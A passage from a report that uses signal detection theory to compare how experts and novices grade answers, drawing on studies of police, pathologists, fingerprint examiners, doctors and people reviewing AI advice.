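| 10 | 10 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.65 | 1.5 |
| 67 | 67 | 0.35 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 180 | 0.50 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.29 | 3.4 |

Each expert therefore has to grade about 67 answers of each kind. The last two rows both describe 200 answers, but the unbalanced set does much worse because its 20 wrong answers limit precision. Smaller differences take many more answers to detect. A study would need about 250 of each kind to tell A from an expert with the same catch rate who rejects 31% of correct answers.

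Studies of groups can spread the grading over many people. If each grader saw ten answers of each kind and graders within a group differed in d' by about 0.5, roughly 11 graders per group could detect a difference as large as the one between A and B. The approximation is rough because each grader sees so few answers, and it ignores differences in difficulty between answers. If all the graders see the same ten errors, adding graders makes the result more precise only for those ten errors.

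## What experience changed in police work and medicine

Researchers have measured both discrimination and threshold in several occupations that involve sorting cases into two kinds. Police officers who judge whether a suspect is lying seem to grow more suspicious with experience, but no more accurate. Pathologists and fingerprint examiners are much better than novices at telling their two kinds of cases apart, and fingerprint examiners also have a different threshold from novices.

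The earlier definitions still apply if H is the share of real problems a person flags and F is the share of sound cases the person flags by mistake. A problem may be a lie, a cancer cell, a patient who needs a specialist, or two fingerprints from different fingers. A negative c still means the person flags readily.

### Suspects who deny a crime

Before interrogating a suspect, police usually hold a calmer interview to decide whether the suspect is lying. The manual for the Reid technique, an influential interrogation method, lists signs of lying to watch for, such as averted eyes, a frozen posture or rehearsed answers. Kassin reports in *On the Psychology of Confessions* that the technique's promoters say trained investigators can judge correctly 85% of the time.

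Meissner and Kassin (2002), in *He's guilty!*, used signal detection theory to examine how training and experience affect judgments of deceit. They first reviewed six earlier studies. Four compared investigators with people who had no relevant experience, and two trained some participants but not others. Neither experience nor training improved discrimination, but both made people more inclined to answer "deceit".

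They then ran an experiment with 44 investigators (25 from Florida and 19 from Ontario), 20 untrained students and 20 students trained to detect lies. Everyone watched one of two videos in which eight suspects repeatedly denied a mock crime. Four of the eight were guilty, though participants knew only that between a quarter and three quarters were lying. The investigators were no better than the students at telling lies from truth, but they were more confident. Investigators with more years of service or special training were more inclined to answer "deceit" but were no more accurate.

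The result for the threshold is firmer than the result for discrimination. Each person judged only four guilty and four innocent suspects, so by the approximation used earlier for Experts A and B, comparing 44 investigators with 20 untrained students would reliably detect a difference in d' only if it was about 0.7 or larger. A difference in c could be half that size and still be detected, because d' is the difference between two z-scores and c is half their sum, which has half the error.

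Other research makes a large undetected improvement unlikely. Kassin cites studies in which police, judges, psychiatrists and customs inspectors detected lies only slightly better than chance, if at all. The main exception is research on high-stakes lies, where results are mixed and police have sometimes done modestly well.

The videos came from an earlier experiment by Kassin and Christina Fong, who randomly assigned students to receive training in the Reid technique or no training. The trained students were less accurate than the others, but gave more reasons for their judgments and were more confident in them. Training also made them more inclined to see guilt. This experiment gives better evidence about cause because, with random assignment, the kind of person who chooses police work can't explain the differences.

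The effect of experience is harder to establish because researchers can't randomly assign people to ten years in the police. Masip, Alonso and colleagues, in *Generalized Communicative Suspicion (GCS) Among Police Officers*, proposed that officers who must constantly question people's truthfulness come to distrust what people say in general. In a later study, *Experienced and novice officers' Generalized Communication Suspicion and veracity judgments* (2016), new officers were no more suspicious or confident than people outside the police, while experienced officers scored higher on both. This fits the idea that the job teaches suspicion, but suspicious officers may also be more likely to stay.

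Officers may come to expect guilt more than lying. In *I'd Know a False Confession if I Saw One*, Kassin, Meissner and Norwick (2005) played confessions instead of denials to investigators and students. Investigators believed 67% of the false confessions, and students believed 46%. If investigators mainly expected lies, they should have believed fewer than the students did.

### Cancer cells and fingerprints

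*The Impact of Speed and Bias on the Cognitive Processes of Experts* (Trueblood, Holmes and colleagues, 2017) compared 37 students with 19 pathologists, nine of whom had completed at least four rotations in blood pathology. Participants judged whether images of white blood cells showed a "blast", an abnormal cell associated with acute leukemia. After 120 training and practice trials, each participant judged 600 images, half of which showed blasts.

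The table gives results from the trials in which participants were told to be as accurate as possible. The study reports d' and c, and this report calculates H and F from them.

| Group | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.79 | 0.26 | 1.45 | −0.07 |
| Pathologists, fewer than four rotations | 0.94 | 0.24 | 2.22 | −0.41 |
| Pathologists, four or more rotations | 0.94 | 0.11 | 2.73 | −0.16 |

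The less experienced pathologists caught many more blasts than the students did and flagged about as many normal cells. Like Expert B's, their c is lower mainly because they discriminated better.

The two groups of pathologists caught the same share of blasts, but the more experienced group flagged only about half as many normal cells.

Trueblood and colleagues conclude that experience raised discrimination and left the threshold unchanged. The rise in discrimination is well supported, since d' rose with experience under every set of instructions, including a one-second time limit. The claim about the threshold is less certain. Only 18 pathologists remained after exclusions, so the study could easily have missed a difference of a few tenths in c.

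The answer key may also have made the pathologists look more accurate than they were. It came from three faculty members at the medical center where the participants worked, and the study used only images on which all three agreed. That removed the most disputable cells, which probably made d' higher than it would be in the clinic. Any mistake the participants shared with the three faculty members also counted as a correct answer.

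The correct answers are more certain in fingerprint research, where the researchers know which finger left each print. *A guide to measuring expert performance in forensic pattern matching* (Robson, Searston and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of 44 professional examiners and 44 novices matched to them by age, gender and education. Each examiner and their matched novice judged the same 24 pairs of prints, which came from real case files and were very hard to tell apart.

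Robson and colleagues treat a match as the signal, but the table treats a *non*-match as the signal, for consistency with the rest of this report. H is therefore the share of non-matching pairs that people called different, and F is the share of matching pairs that they called different. The rates come from the published counts, and d' and c are calculated here.

| Group | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
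| Novices | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.48 | +0.29 |
| Examiners | 0.88 | 0.23 | 1.92 | −0.22 |

The examiners discriminated far better than the novices. They also needed more evidence before declaring a match, and Robson and colleagues describe them as more careful in this respect.

Greater caution alone would have achieved much less. If the novices had adopted the examiners' threshold (c) and kept their own discrimination (d'), they would have caught 68% of the non-matching pairs instead of 48%, but they would also have rejected 49% of the true matches instead of 30%. The examiners caught 88% of the non-matching pairs and rejected fewer true matches than the novices did, which a change of threshold alone could not produce.

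Another fingerprint study, *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the same pattern. Examiners never called a non-matching pair a match, while novices did so for 24.6% of those pairs. Examiners missed 14.2% of the true matches, and novices missed 34.2%. The examiners' caution is appropriate because a false match can help convict an innocent person.

Both studies compare people who already had the job with people who didn't, so they can't show how much of the examiners' skill came from experience. People who were already skilled may have been more likely to apply for the work and pass the training.

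### Pneumonia without a full answer key

The studies so far relied on a complete answer key, which hospitals rarely have. If a radiologist diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, the patient gets treated, and nobody may ever find out whether the diagnosis was right. If the radiologist misses pneumonia, the patient often comes back sicker. The records therefore show how many patients each radiologist diagnosed and roughly how many cases each one missed, but not how many patients without pneumonia each one diagnosed by mistake.

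David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found a way around this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (2022), using records from the US health system for veterans. Their method relies on quasi-random assignment. Which radiologist reads a patient's X-ray depends largely on who is working at the time, so radiologists at the same hospital see similar patients, about the same share of whom have pneumonia.

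Every ill patient is either diagnosed or missed, which gives

false diagnoses = all diagnoses + misses − ill patients.

Nobody knows the last number, but it should be the same for two radiologists who read equal numbers of X-rays from similar patients. It cancels when one radiologist's total is subtracted from the other's:

difference in false diagnoses = difference in diagnoses + difference in misses.

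Suppose one radiologist diagnoses 30 more patients per thousand than a colleague and also misses 5 more cases. That radiologist must have made 35 more false diagnoses, so the colleague does better on both kinds of error. We can conclude this without knowing how many patients were ill.

The same reasoning tests whether radiologists differ only in threshold. If they all had the same ROC curve, a radiologist who diagnosed more patients would be further along it. Each extra diagnosis would go either to an ill patient, which prevents a miss, or to a healthy one, which leaves the number of misses unchanged, so misses could never increase as diagnoses rose.

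Chan, Gentzkow and Yu found that radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, so the radiologists must have differed in skill. The economists estimate that skill accounts for 39% of the variation in diagnostic decisions.

The three argue that the less skilled radiologists diagnosed more patients because missing a case of pneumonia does more harm than treating a healthy patient. A radiologist therefore does best to diagnose pneumonia when in doubt, and less skilled radiologists are in doubt more often.

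The formula given earlier for the best threshold, c = ln β / d', shows the effect. If two radiologists each see 1,000 patients, 100 of them with pneumonia, and both consider a miss 20 times as bad as a false diagnosis, then β is 9/20, or 0.45, for both.

| Radiologist | d' | Best c | Diagnoses | False diagnoses | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More skilled | 3 | −0.27 | 194 | 98 | 4 |
| Less skilled | 2 | −0.40 | 339 | 247 | 8 |

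The less skilled radiologist diagnoses 145 more patients and still misses twice as many cases. An administrator who saw only the diagnoses might ask this radiologist to be less cautious, which would cause even more misses. The two radiologists have the same priorities, and their thresholds differ only because their skill does. Likewise, a difference in discrimination between two groups of graders can cause a difference in threshold, even if neither group is more suspicious.

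This method miscounts missed cases, because some patients with missed pneumonia recover without coming back, and some patients develop pneumonia only after the X-ray. If patients are assigned to radiologists close to randomly, these errors affect all the radiologists about equally, so they distort the comparison less than the totals. Calculating each radiologist's actual discrimination, rather than just comparing radiologists, also requires a statistical model and an estimate of how many patients were ill.

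### Family doctors and suspected cancer

In England, patients whose family doctor refers them urgently for suspected cancer should see a specialist within two weeks. General practices differ widely in how many of their urgent referrals turn out to be cancer. In *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018) investigated whether this variation reflects differences in discrimination or in threshold.

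Researchers gave 216 doctors the same 44 short descriptions of patients who might have lung cancer. The researchers used each patient's age, smoking history, symptoms and X-ray result to calculate the risk of lung cancer within a year. Half of the patients had a high enough risk for urgent referral under national guidelines.

On average the doctors had a d' of 0.77 and a c of +0.50. They referred 46% of the patients who needed it and 23% of those who didn't. Doctors from practices whose referrals more often turned out to be cancer had higher thresholds, so they were more reluctant to refer, but their discrimination was no better. An earlier study had suggested that a practice does good work if many of its referrals are cancer and it misses few of its cancer patients, but reluctance to refer can by itself raise the share of referrals that are cancer.

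Much of the range in the doctors' discrimination may be noise, though Kostopoulou and colleagues call it "highly variable", with values of d' from −0.28 to 1.91. A d' based on 22 cases of each kind has a standard error of about 0.4 (calculated here), and the doctors' values had a standard deviation of 0.36, so doctors with identical discrimination would have produced about the same spread. Their thresholds had a standard deviation of 0.75, almost four times what chance would produce, so the doctors did differ in how readily they referred.

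Averages over groups of doctors are less noisy, and they show no advantage for experience. H and F in this table are calculated from the published averages.

| Years in general practice | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.83 | +0.41 |
| 6 to 10 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.77 | +0.43 |
| 11 to 17 | 0.48 | 0.21 | 0.83 | +0.51 |
| 18 to 36 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.66 | +0.67 |

The most experienced doctors had the lowest discrimination, with statistically significant differences from two of the other three groups. They also appeared the most reluctant to refer, but experience had no significant effect on c. Kostopoulou and colleagues warn against strong conclusions because they did not recruit a representative sample of doctors at each level of experience. The answer key also followed 2015 guidelines, which may have counted against doctors who had learned other rules earlier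 in their careers.

The low d' of the whole sample reflects the difficulty of the cases as much as the doctors' ability. The median risk was about 3% among patients who didn't need referral and about 8% among those who did, and each description mentioned at most two symptoms, so even a very good doctor would struggle to tell the two groups apart.

### Valid cues and reliable feedback

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein gave a well-known explanation of why experience builds skill in some occupations and not in others. They argued that people develop sound intuitive judgment only if their work offers valid cues, meaning observable signs that go with the right answer, and they get enough practice and feedback to learn those cues.

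Lie detection seems to offer neither. Kassin describes a Florida man who became a prime suspect in a murder because he blushed and looked embarrassed. The investigators did not know he had a social anxiety disorder. In another case, detectives suspected a 14-year-old boy of killing his sister because he showed too little emotion. Both confessed under interrogation, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

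These cases also show how feedback can mislead. An investigator who wrongly decides that a suspect is guilty may then obtain a confession, which seems to confirm the decision. Someone learning from such outcomes would become more confident and more inclined to see guilt, but no more accurate, as the studies of police found.

In contrast, the students who classified blood cells had no medical background but reached a d' of 1.45 after 120 training and practice trials, at least half of them with immediate feedback. They were about as accurate on blasts they had never seen (75% correct) as on those they had practiced on (76%), so they had learned what blasts look like and not just memorized the images.

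Comparing police officers with pathologists is a weak test of the explanation, because the two groups differ in many other ways. Training experiments are more informative because they change little besides what people look for. Training in the Reid technique taught students to rely on behavior and made them less accurate. In *Statistical feature training improves fingerprint-matching accuracy in novices and professional fingerprint examiners*, novices learned which features of a print to use. Their d' rose from 0.84 to 1.01, while that of untrained novices fell from 0.47 to 0.28. This result supports the explanation only modestly, because the gain was small and the trained group was already ahead before the training.

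Both kinds of training also lowered the threshold for flagging. The students became more inclined to see guilt, and the novices became more inclined to say that two prints came from different fingers. People who have just learned which signs to look for may find more of them, whether or not the signs are valid.

Fingerprint examiners are hard to reconcile with the part of the explanation that concerns feedback, because they became highly skilled even though they seldom learn whether a verdict was right. As Robson and colleagues note, nobody can know for certain who left a print at a real crime scene. Examiners do have good cues, and *Beyond minutiae* cites research in which experts were better than novices at finding specific features in prints.

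Formal study probably isn't the whole reason. In *The low prevalence effect in fingerprint comparison amongst forensic science trainees*, trainees were only slightly better than novices at telling prints apart (0.73 against 0.70 on the study's scale). Examiners may learn from practice prints whose source is known, from colleagues who check their work, or from seeing thousands of prints. Valid cues therefore seem necessary for discrimination to improve, but other ways of learning may be able to replace feedback on real cases.

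Family doctors have some useful cues for spotting cancer, but they don't always weigh them well. In Kostopoulou's study, weight loss led doctors to refer many patients whose risk was too low to justify it, and breathlessness led them to overlook high-risk patients, usually because they suspected a different lung disease. Doctors have little chance to correct these errors through practice, because only about 9% of urgent referrals in a typical practice turn out to be cancer, and patients whose cancer they missed may be diagnosed elsewhere.

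Grading AI answers without an answer key is most like family medicine. The answer contains evidence about whether it is correct, and an expert knows better than a novice what to look for. But graders rarely find out which of their verdicts were wrong. If they accept a wrong answer, it may cause trouble later and be discovered. If they reject a correct one, they usually never find out, just as a radiologist usually never learns that a patient treated for pneumonia was healthy. If this comparison holds, experts should discriminate better than novices because they know the subject, but years of grading may add little except a firmer habit of accepting or rejecting.

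The comparison with police work fails when graders can check the answer itself. A police officer has to judge a denial from what the suspect says and does, but a grader can often run the code, look up the source or redo the calculation. Graders who do this regularly get the same quick and reliable feedback that the students had with blood cells, and their discrimination could improve in the same way. Judging an answer by how fluent or confident it sounds is more like judging a denial by whether the suspect looks away.

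Unlike blood cells and fingerprints, AI answers also change over time. A blast cell looks the same from year to year, so a pathologist can keep using what they learned on a rotation. AI developers release new models every few months, and a sign that helped graders spot one model's mistakes may be useless for the next. Knowledge of the subject should stay useful longer than familiarity with one model's errors.

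## What moves a grader's threshold

A grader should reject answers readily if most of them are wrong, or if a missed error does far more harm than a false rejection. Judging a group of experts too skeptical therefore requires knowing where their threshold should be.

### The best threshold

The formula given earlier for the best threshold, c = ln β / d', comes from comparing the expected harm of the two verdicts. Accepting an answer does harm if it is wrong, and rejecting it does harm if it is correct. Rejection is the better choice when

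P(wrong, given the impression) × cost of a missed error > P(correct, given the impression) × cost of a false rejection.

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is wrong, given the grader's impression of it, equal the odds before reading multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely a wrong answer is to give that impression than a correct one. The grader should therefore reject the answer when the likelihood ratio is above β, which is the odds before reading that the answer is correct, multiplied by the harm of a false rejection relative to that of a missed error.

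In the equal-width model, an impression at position x has a likelihood ratio of exp[d'(x − d'/2)]. The logarithm of this ratio is d' times the distance of x from the midpoint between the curves. The cut-off is a distance c from that midpoint, so at the best cut-off d' × c equals ln β, which gives the formula.

Suppose 90% of the answers are correct. The table shows the best threshold for a weak grader (d' = 1) and a strong one (d' = 2), depending on how many false rejections are as bad as one missed error.

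| One missed error equals | β | Best c, d' = 1 | H | F | Best c, d' = 2 | H | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 false rejection | 9 | +2.20 | 0.04 | <0.01 | +1.10 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| 9 false rejections | 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| 20 false rejections | 0.45 | −0.80 | 0.90 | 0.62 | −0.40 | 0.92 | 0.27 |

If the two errors are equally bad, the weak grader should accept almost everything. It then judges 90.1% of the answers correctly, barely more than the 90% it would get by accepting them all unread. With a neutral threshold, it would get only 69% right. The strong grader can reject more answers, and it gets 93% right.

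The weak grader's best threshold is always further from neutral, because unreliable impressions should count for less against the base rate and the consequences of errors. Which grader looks more skeptical depends on β. It is the strong grader in the first row and the weak one in the last row, which matches the pattern among the radiologists Chan, Gentzkow and Yu studied.

Because β = exp(c × d'), the formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a missed error must be than a false rejection for a given threshold to be the best one. The novice and Expert A from the earlier example both have a d' of 0.99, with thresholds of +0.50 and −0.50. On a set with 90% correct answers, the novice's threshold is best if a missed error is about 5.5 times as bad as a false rejection, and Expert A's is best if it is about 15 times as bad. Either could be reasonable, the novice's for grading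 casual trivia, for example, and Expert A's for grading drug doses.

### When the grader already has an answer

People often work out their own answer before they see the AI's. Berger and colleagues model this case by assuming that people keep their answer whenever the AI agrees with it, so the threshold matters only when the two disagree. If the person alone is right with probability q and the AI with probability a, and their errors are independent, the person's final accuracy, in the terms used here, is

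qa + q(1 − a)H + (1 − q)a(1 − F).

The terms cover the cases where both are right, where the person rightly rejects the AI's answer, and where the person rightly switches to it. In the model, a neutral threshold is best when the person and the AI are equally accurate. People should be more lenient if the AI is more accurate than they are, and more skeptical if it is less accurate.

The model also gives a value for β, though the paper doesn't write it out. In a disagreement, the AI is right with a probability proportional to (1 − q)a and wrong with one proportional to q(1 − a). With equal costs,

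β = [a / (1 − a)] / [q / (1 − q)],

which is the AI's odds of being right divided by the person's.

Two of the ten datasets show how much this can vary. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%, so β was about 6.4. Berger and colleagues conclude that these people would have done much better just by accepting more advice. In the other, people judging whether book reviews were positive were slightly more accurate than the AI (88% against 84%), so β was about 0.7. Their threshold was already close to neutral, and only a large gain in discrimination would have helped.

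Across all ten datasets, the AI disagreed and was right in 21% of cases and disagreed and was wrong in 13%, so β is about 1.6. With the d' of 0.43 calculated earlier for these people, the best threshold would have been about +1.1, but their actual threshold was −0.63. They ended up right in about 52% of the disagreements, compared with about 63% at the best threshold and 62% if they had always taken the AI's answer. These figures are rough because they come from treating averages across very different tasks as if they described one typical person.

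Skepticism here seems to come largely from having already committed to an answer. The paper compares advice-taking with having a second person, who hasn't seen the AI's answer, break the tie. The second person sided with the AI in 71% of the cases where it was right and against it in 47% of those where it was wrong. By this report's calculation, that is a d' of 0.48 and a c of +0.31. Second people discriminated about as well as people who had to reconsider their own answer, but their threshold was almost one standard deviation more lenient.

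People also didn't adjust their thresholds to their own ability. Berger and colleagues found no systematic difference between strong and weak performers in discrimination or threshold, even though weak performers have the most to gain from accepting advice.

### Telling people how many errors to expect

In the confession experiment described earlier, police investigators believed far more of the false confessions than students did. Kassin and colleagues suspected that the investigators were assuming the base rate from their job, where false confessions are probably much rarer than the experiment's 50%. To test this, they showed the same ten videotaped confessions to 20 new investigators and 21 new students, and told them that exactly half were true.

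In this table, H is the share of false confessions that people rejected and F is the share of true ones. Both come from the published rates for people who watched the videos, and d' and c are calculated here.

| Group | Told that half were true | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | No | 0.26 | 0.42 | −0.43 | +0.42 |
| Investigators | Yes | 0.47 | 0.50 | −0.08 | +0.04 |
| Students | No | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.14 | +0.08 |
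| Students | Yes | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The information brought the investigators' threshold almost exactly to neutral, but they still couldn't tell true confessions from false ones. Their accuracy was 48.5%, no better than chance, and they remained more confident than the students. Without the information, investigators were right only 42% of the time, so accuracy may have improved somewhat. But the rise in d' is only about 1.5 times its standard error, while the change in c is about three times its standard error.

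The experiment may exaggerate how easily people change their standard of evidence. Someone who knows that five of ten confessions are true can reach a neutral threshold by judging five true and five false.

Masip and Herrero (2017), in *Examining police officers' response bias in judging veracity*, tested the effect of expectations without stating a base rate. They wrote ten short stories in which someone denied having done something wrong. Each story contained one clue that the person was lying and one that the person was honest, so there was no right answer and discrimination could not affect the judgments. Five stories were about police matters, such as arson, and five about private ones, such as a canceled vacation.

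Police officers judged the person to be lying in 38% of the police stories, compared with 32% for students. The two groups didn't differ on the private stories. This suggests that officers expect more lies at work and lower their threshold for calling something a lie there, without distrusting everyone. But the difference is small, and it was clearest among new officers, about half of whom had served for less than a year, so long experience is unlikely to explain it.

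### Telling people to be skeptical

Many chatbots display a warning that their answers may contain mistakes. Peters and Scharlau (2025) tested a similar instruction in *Interacting with fallible AI*, in four experiments with 131 people. Participants classified either abstract shapes as one of two types or images as real or AI-generated, first alone and then with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, steadily worsened until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

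The researchers told all participants that the AI was good at the task but made some errors. They also told half of them that people could often sense these errors, and to stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. The table shows how often each group's final answer differed from wrong advice (H) and from correct advice (F). The d' and c values are this report's calculations from the study's counts.

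| Instruction | H | F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay skeptical | 0.56 | 0.15 | 1.19 | +0.45 |
| Neutral | 0.54 | 0.14 | 1.17 | +0.49 |

The skeptical group rejected slightly more advice of both kinds than the neutral group, but the two groups were nearly identical. Peters and Scharlau measured performance by how much the advice raised people's d' on the sorting task. The increase was 0.85 in the skeptical group and 0.89 in the neutral one, a difference they describe as no change with a small tendency to get worse. Only one of the four experiments showed the benefit they expected.

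The instruction hardly moved the threshold, so the experiment can't show what a real increase in skepticism would do. The formula suggests it would have lowered accuracy. About 80% of the advice was correct, which makes β about 3.9 and the best c about +1.2, so both groups were already too skeptical to get the most answers right. Their final answers were right 79% of the time, about as often as if they had copied the AI every time.

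A much stronger warning did help in a different task. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) studied software that draws a red box around suspicious areas on mammograms, the X-ray images used in breast screening. Each of its three experiments had 40 participants who had no medical training but had learned what the cancers in the images looked like. Half read about the software's benefits and half about its dangers.

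In the first experiment, Kunar and Watson warned people only that they were likely to miss a cancer if they used the boxes incorrectly. The warning had no detectable effect on errors, discrimination or threshold. In the second, they told people that the boxes were often incorrect and to ignore them. When the box was in the wrong place, the warned group missed fewer cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Their d' was clearly higher in these cases, while their c was about the same. When the box was in the right place, they missed no more cancers than the other group.

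The third experiment repeated this with cancers in only 10% of the images, which is closer to the rate in real screening but still far above it. The warning again improved discrimination, but it also made people less willing to report a cancer. Compared with the group that had read about the benefits, they raised fewer false alarms and missed about as many cancers.

The two studies probably differ because only the mammogram readers could use the warning to find more evidence. The cancers were easy to recognize once someone looked straight at them, so a reader who stopped relying on the box could spot one elsewhere in the image. The people sorting shapes and photographs were already looking at all the evidence, so being told to "stay cautious" gave them nothing new to check. The warned mammogram readers didn't take longer than the others, so they may have searched differently and not just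 more.

The size of the benefit is uncertain because Kunar and Watson had no neutral group. Some of the difference may come from the praise for the software, which could have made the other readers trust the boxes too much.

### How the AI presents its work

The way an AI presents its work can move a grader's threshold without any instruction to the grader. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a proposed theme connected some of them. A control group worked without AI. Three groups saw a recommendation from GPT-4, either alone, with an explanation, or with tools for exploring other interpretations. The fifth group got help exploring the evidence but no recommendation, which is called hypothesis-driven support.

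None of the designs had a clear effect on discrimination, but all three that included a recommendation made people more willing to accept a theme. The threshold moved by 0.19 with a recommendation alone, by 0.21 with the exploration tools and by 0.34 with an explanation. In the hypothesis-driven group it moved by 0.09, which wasn't statistically significant. There is fairly convincing evidence that the threshold moved less in this group than in the explanation group, but 0.09 and 0.19 are too close to show that the hypothesis-driven design and a recommendation alone have different effects.

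Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" because overall accuracy was about the same in every group. But the control group was very strict, with a threshold 1.16 away from neutral. If about half of the proposed themes were real, and accepting a false theme was as bad as rejecting a real one, then the best threshold was neutral and the recommendations moved people toward it.

People who knew more about the task discriminated better, but their threshold was no different. The paper concludes that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. That doesn't follow, because the two groups could have the same average threshold even if recommendations moved one group's threshold more than the other's. Testing the claim would require comparing the size of the shift at different levels of knowledge, preferably with real experts, since the participants came from the general public.

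The study of written traces by Chen and colleagues found a shift in the opposite direction, but its overseers were language models rather than people. They rejected correct restaurant recommendations more often when a detailed account of the checking accompanied them. The size of the increase varied widely between models. With the most elaborate account, the false rejection rate rose from 58% to 96% for Qwen3-Next, from 53% to 75% for MiniMax-M2.5 and from 37% to 58% for Gemma 3. The rates for the two Claude Opus models rose by 8 and 11 points, and neither model showed a statistically clear trend.

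The models' stated reasons help explain the shift. When the reviews didn't name the restaurant, the models cited the missing name in about 60% of their false rejections. Adding the names eliminated this reason and lowered Qwen3-Next's false rejection rate from 96% to 65%. In about half of the remaining false rejections, the model treated a requirement as failed because no review confirmed it. More detailed accounts made this more common in two of the models, possibly because each extra claim gave them something else they couldn't confirm.

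Chen and colleagues also calculate that, in a batch of 1,000 recommendations, half of them flawed, the added suspicion from the detailed account would prevent seven missed errors and add 105 false rejections. The detailed account would therefore be worthwhile only if one missed error were at least 15 times as bad as one false rejection. The true break-even point could be much higher or lower, because the estimate depends on the handful of misses mentioned earlier.

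### Training

Teaching people about errors can make them suspicious of everything. The best-known example is the Bad News game. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023), the reanalysis described earlier, found the same rise in general skepticism among players of a similar game, Go Viral!. In four later replications of a Bad News study, belief in true tweets fell about as much as belief in false ones.

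This conclusion is disputed. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2026), in *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation against misinformation*, reanalyzed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants and found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination. The games may therefore help somewhat on average, and the claim that they *only* make people more skeptical is best supported for the studies in the earlier reanalysis.

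Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that c can change even when a grader's cut-off stays put, because the two bell curves can move instead. If a game makes every headline look more false, a player who keeps the same standard will reject more headlines, and c will fall just as if the standard had changed. The same could happen with experts who notice small flaws that novices overlook in correct answers. These experts would look skeptical, but asking them to be more lenient wouldn't address the cause, because they would need to know which flaws should count.

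Training in spotting AI-generated pictures has had mixed results. In an earlier study of face portraits, training raised accuracy on AI-generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. The gain was larger than the loss, so discrimination improved, but people also became more inclined to judge faces as AI-generated.

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* tested whether training could avoid this side effect. An expert gave 32 US intelligence analysts a 30-minute lesson on five kinds of signs that an image is fake, such as impossible anatomy, waxy textures and inconsistent shadows. The few real photographs in the lesson had ordinary flaws, such as compression marks, to teach analysts that a flaw alone doesn't prove an image is fake. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and 40 afterward.

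As reported earlier, d' rose by 0.36 and the threshold moved by a statistically insignificant 0.12 toward answering "AI". The study attributes the improvement to a 14.2-point rise in accuracy on real images. But that figure is the interaction between the order of the two image sets and the phase of the test. If the two sets had been equally hard and the two groups equally able, it would have been zero no matter how much the lesson taught them.

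Averaged over the two groups, accuracy rose after the lesson from about 64% to 67% on real images and from about 78% to 86% on AI-generated ones (calculated here from the published coefficients). These figures imply a rise in d' of about 0.39 and a shift in c of about −0.11, very close to the values in the study's own signal detection analysis. So the lesson improved discrimination without making analysts worse at recognizing real photographs, though most of the gain came from catching more AI-generated images.

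Analysts with no experience in digital forensics gained the most, about 9 points, while those with more than a year of experience gained 2. The experienced analysts started 11 points ahead, so they may already have known many of the signs. With only about ten people in each group, the difference in gains could also be due to chance.

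## What experts do when they judge AI output

In several experiments, researchers gave people with different amounts of expertise both correct and incorrect AI output, and reported how often each group accepted each kind. Those two rates are enough to estimate discrimination (d') and threshold (c), although most of the researchers were studying something else, usually automation bias, which is the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. All values of d' and c below were calculated for this report from the published rates.

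### Radiologists with a misleading assistant

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. For each image, they saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

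| Radiologists | Rated correctly, suggestion right | Rated correctly, suggestion wrong | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | −0.02 | +0.84 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 0.21 | +0.78 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 0.81 | +0.52 |

The last two columns treat each rating as accepting or rejecting the suggestion. A correct rating counts as a catch when the suggestion was wrong, and an incorrect rating counts as a false rejection when the suggestion was right.

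On this reading, all three groups rejected 18% to 20% of the correct suggestions, but the very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong ones as the inexperienced radiologists did. This resembles the difference between Expert B and the novice. The threshold measure c is lower for the very experienced group, but they did not reject more correct suggestions, so most of their advantage comes from better discrimination. But they still misread more than half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions.

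Radiologists rated the mammogram, not the suggestion, so a rating only approximates whether they accepted the suggestion. When the suggestion is right, the rating shows this exactly, because any other rating rejects it. When the suggestion is wrong, a radiologist can reject it and then choose a different wrong category, which the calculation counts as accepting it. The true catch rate is therefore at least as high as the one in the table. The true d' is also at least as high, and the true c is the same or lower.

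The error can be large. Someone who ignored the suggestions and picked one of five categories at random would reject 80% of the right suggestions and 80% of the wrong ones, so their true d' would be 0. Their ratings would be correct 20% of the time whether the suggestion was right or wrong, and the calculation would give a d' of −1.68. So the value near zero for the inexperienced radiologists doesn't show that they were unable to tell right suggestions from wrong ones.

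It could also exaggerate the benefit of experience if experienced radiologists rejected no more wrong suggestions than the others but were better at finding the right category afterward. Dratsch and colleagues found separate evidence against this when they measured how strongly each group followed suggestions that were too high. The average degree of bias was 4.0 for inexperienced radiologists, 2.4 for moderately experienced ones and 1.2 for very experienced ones.

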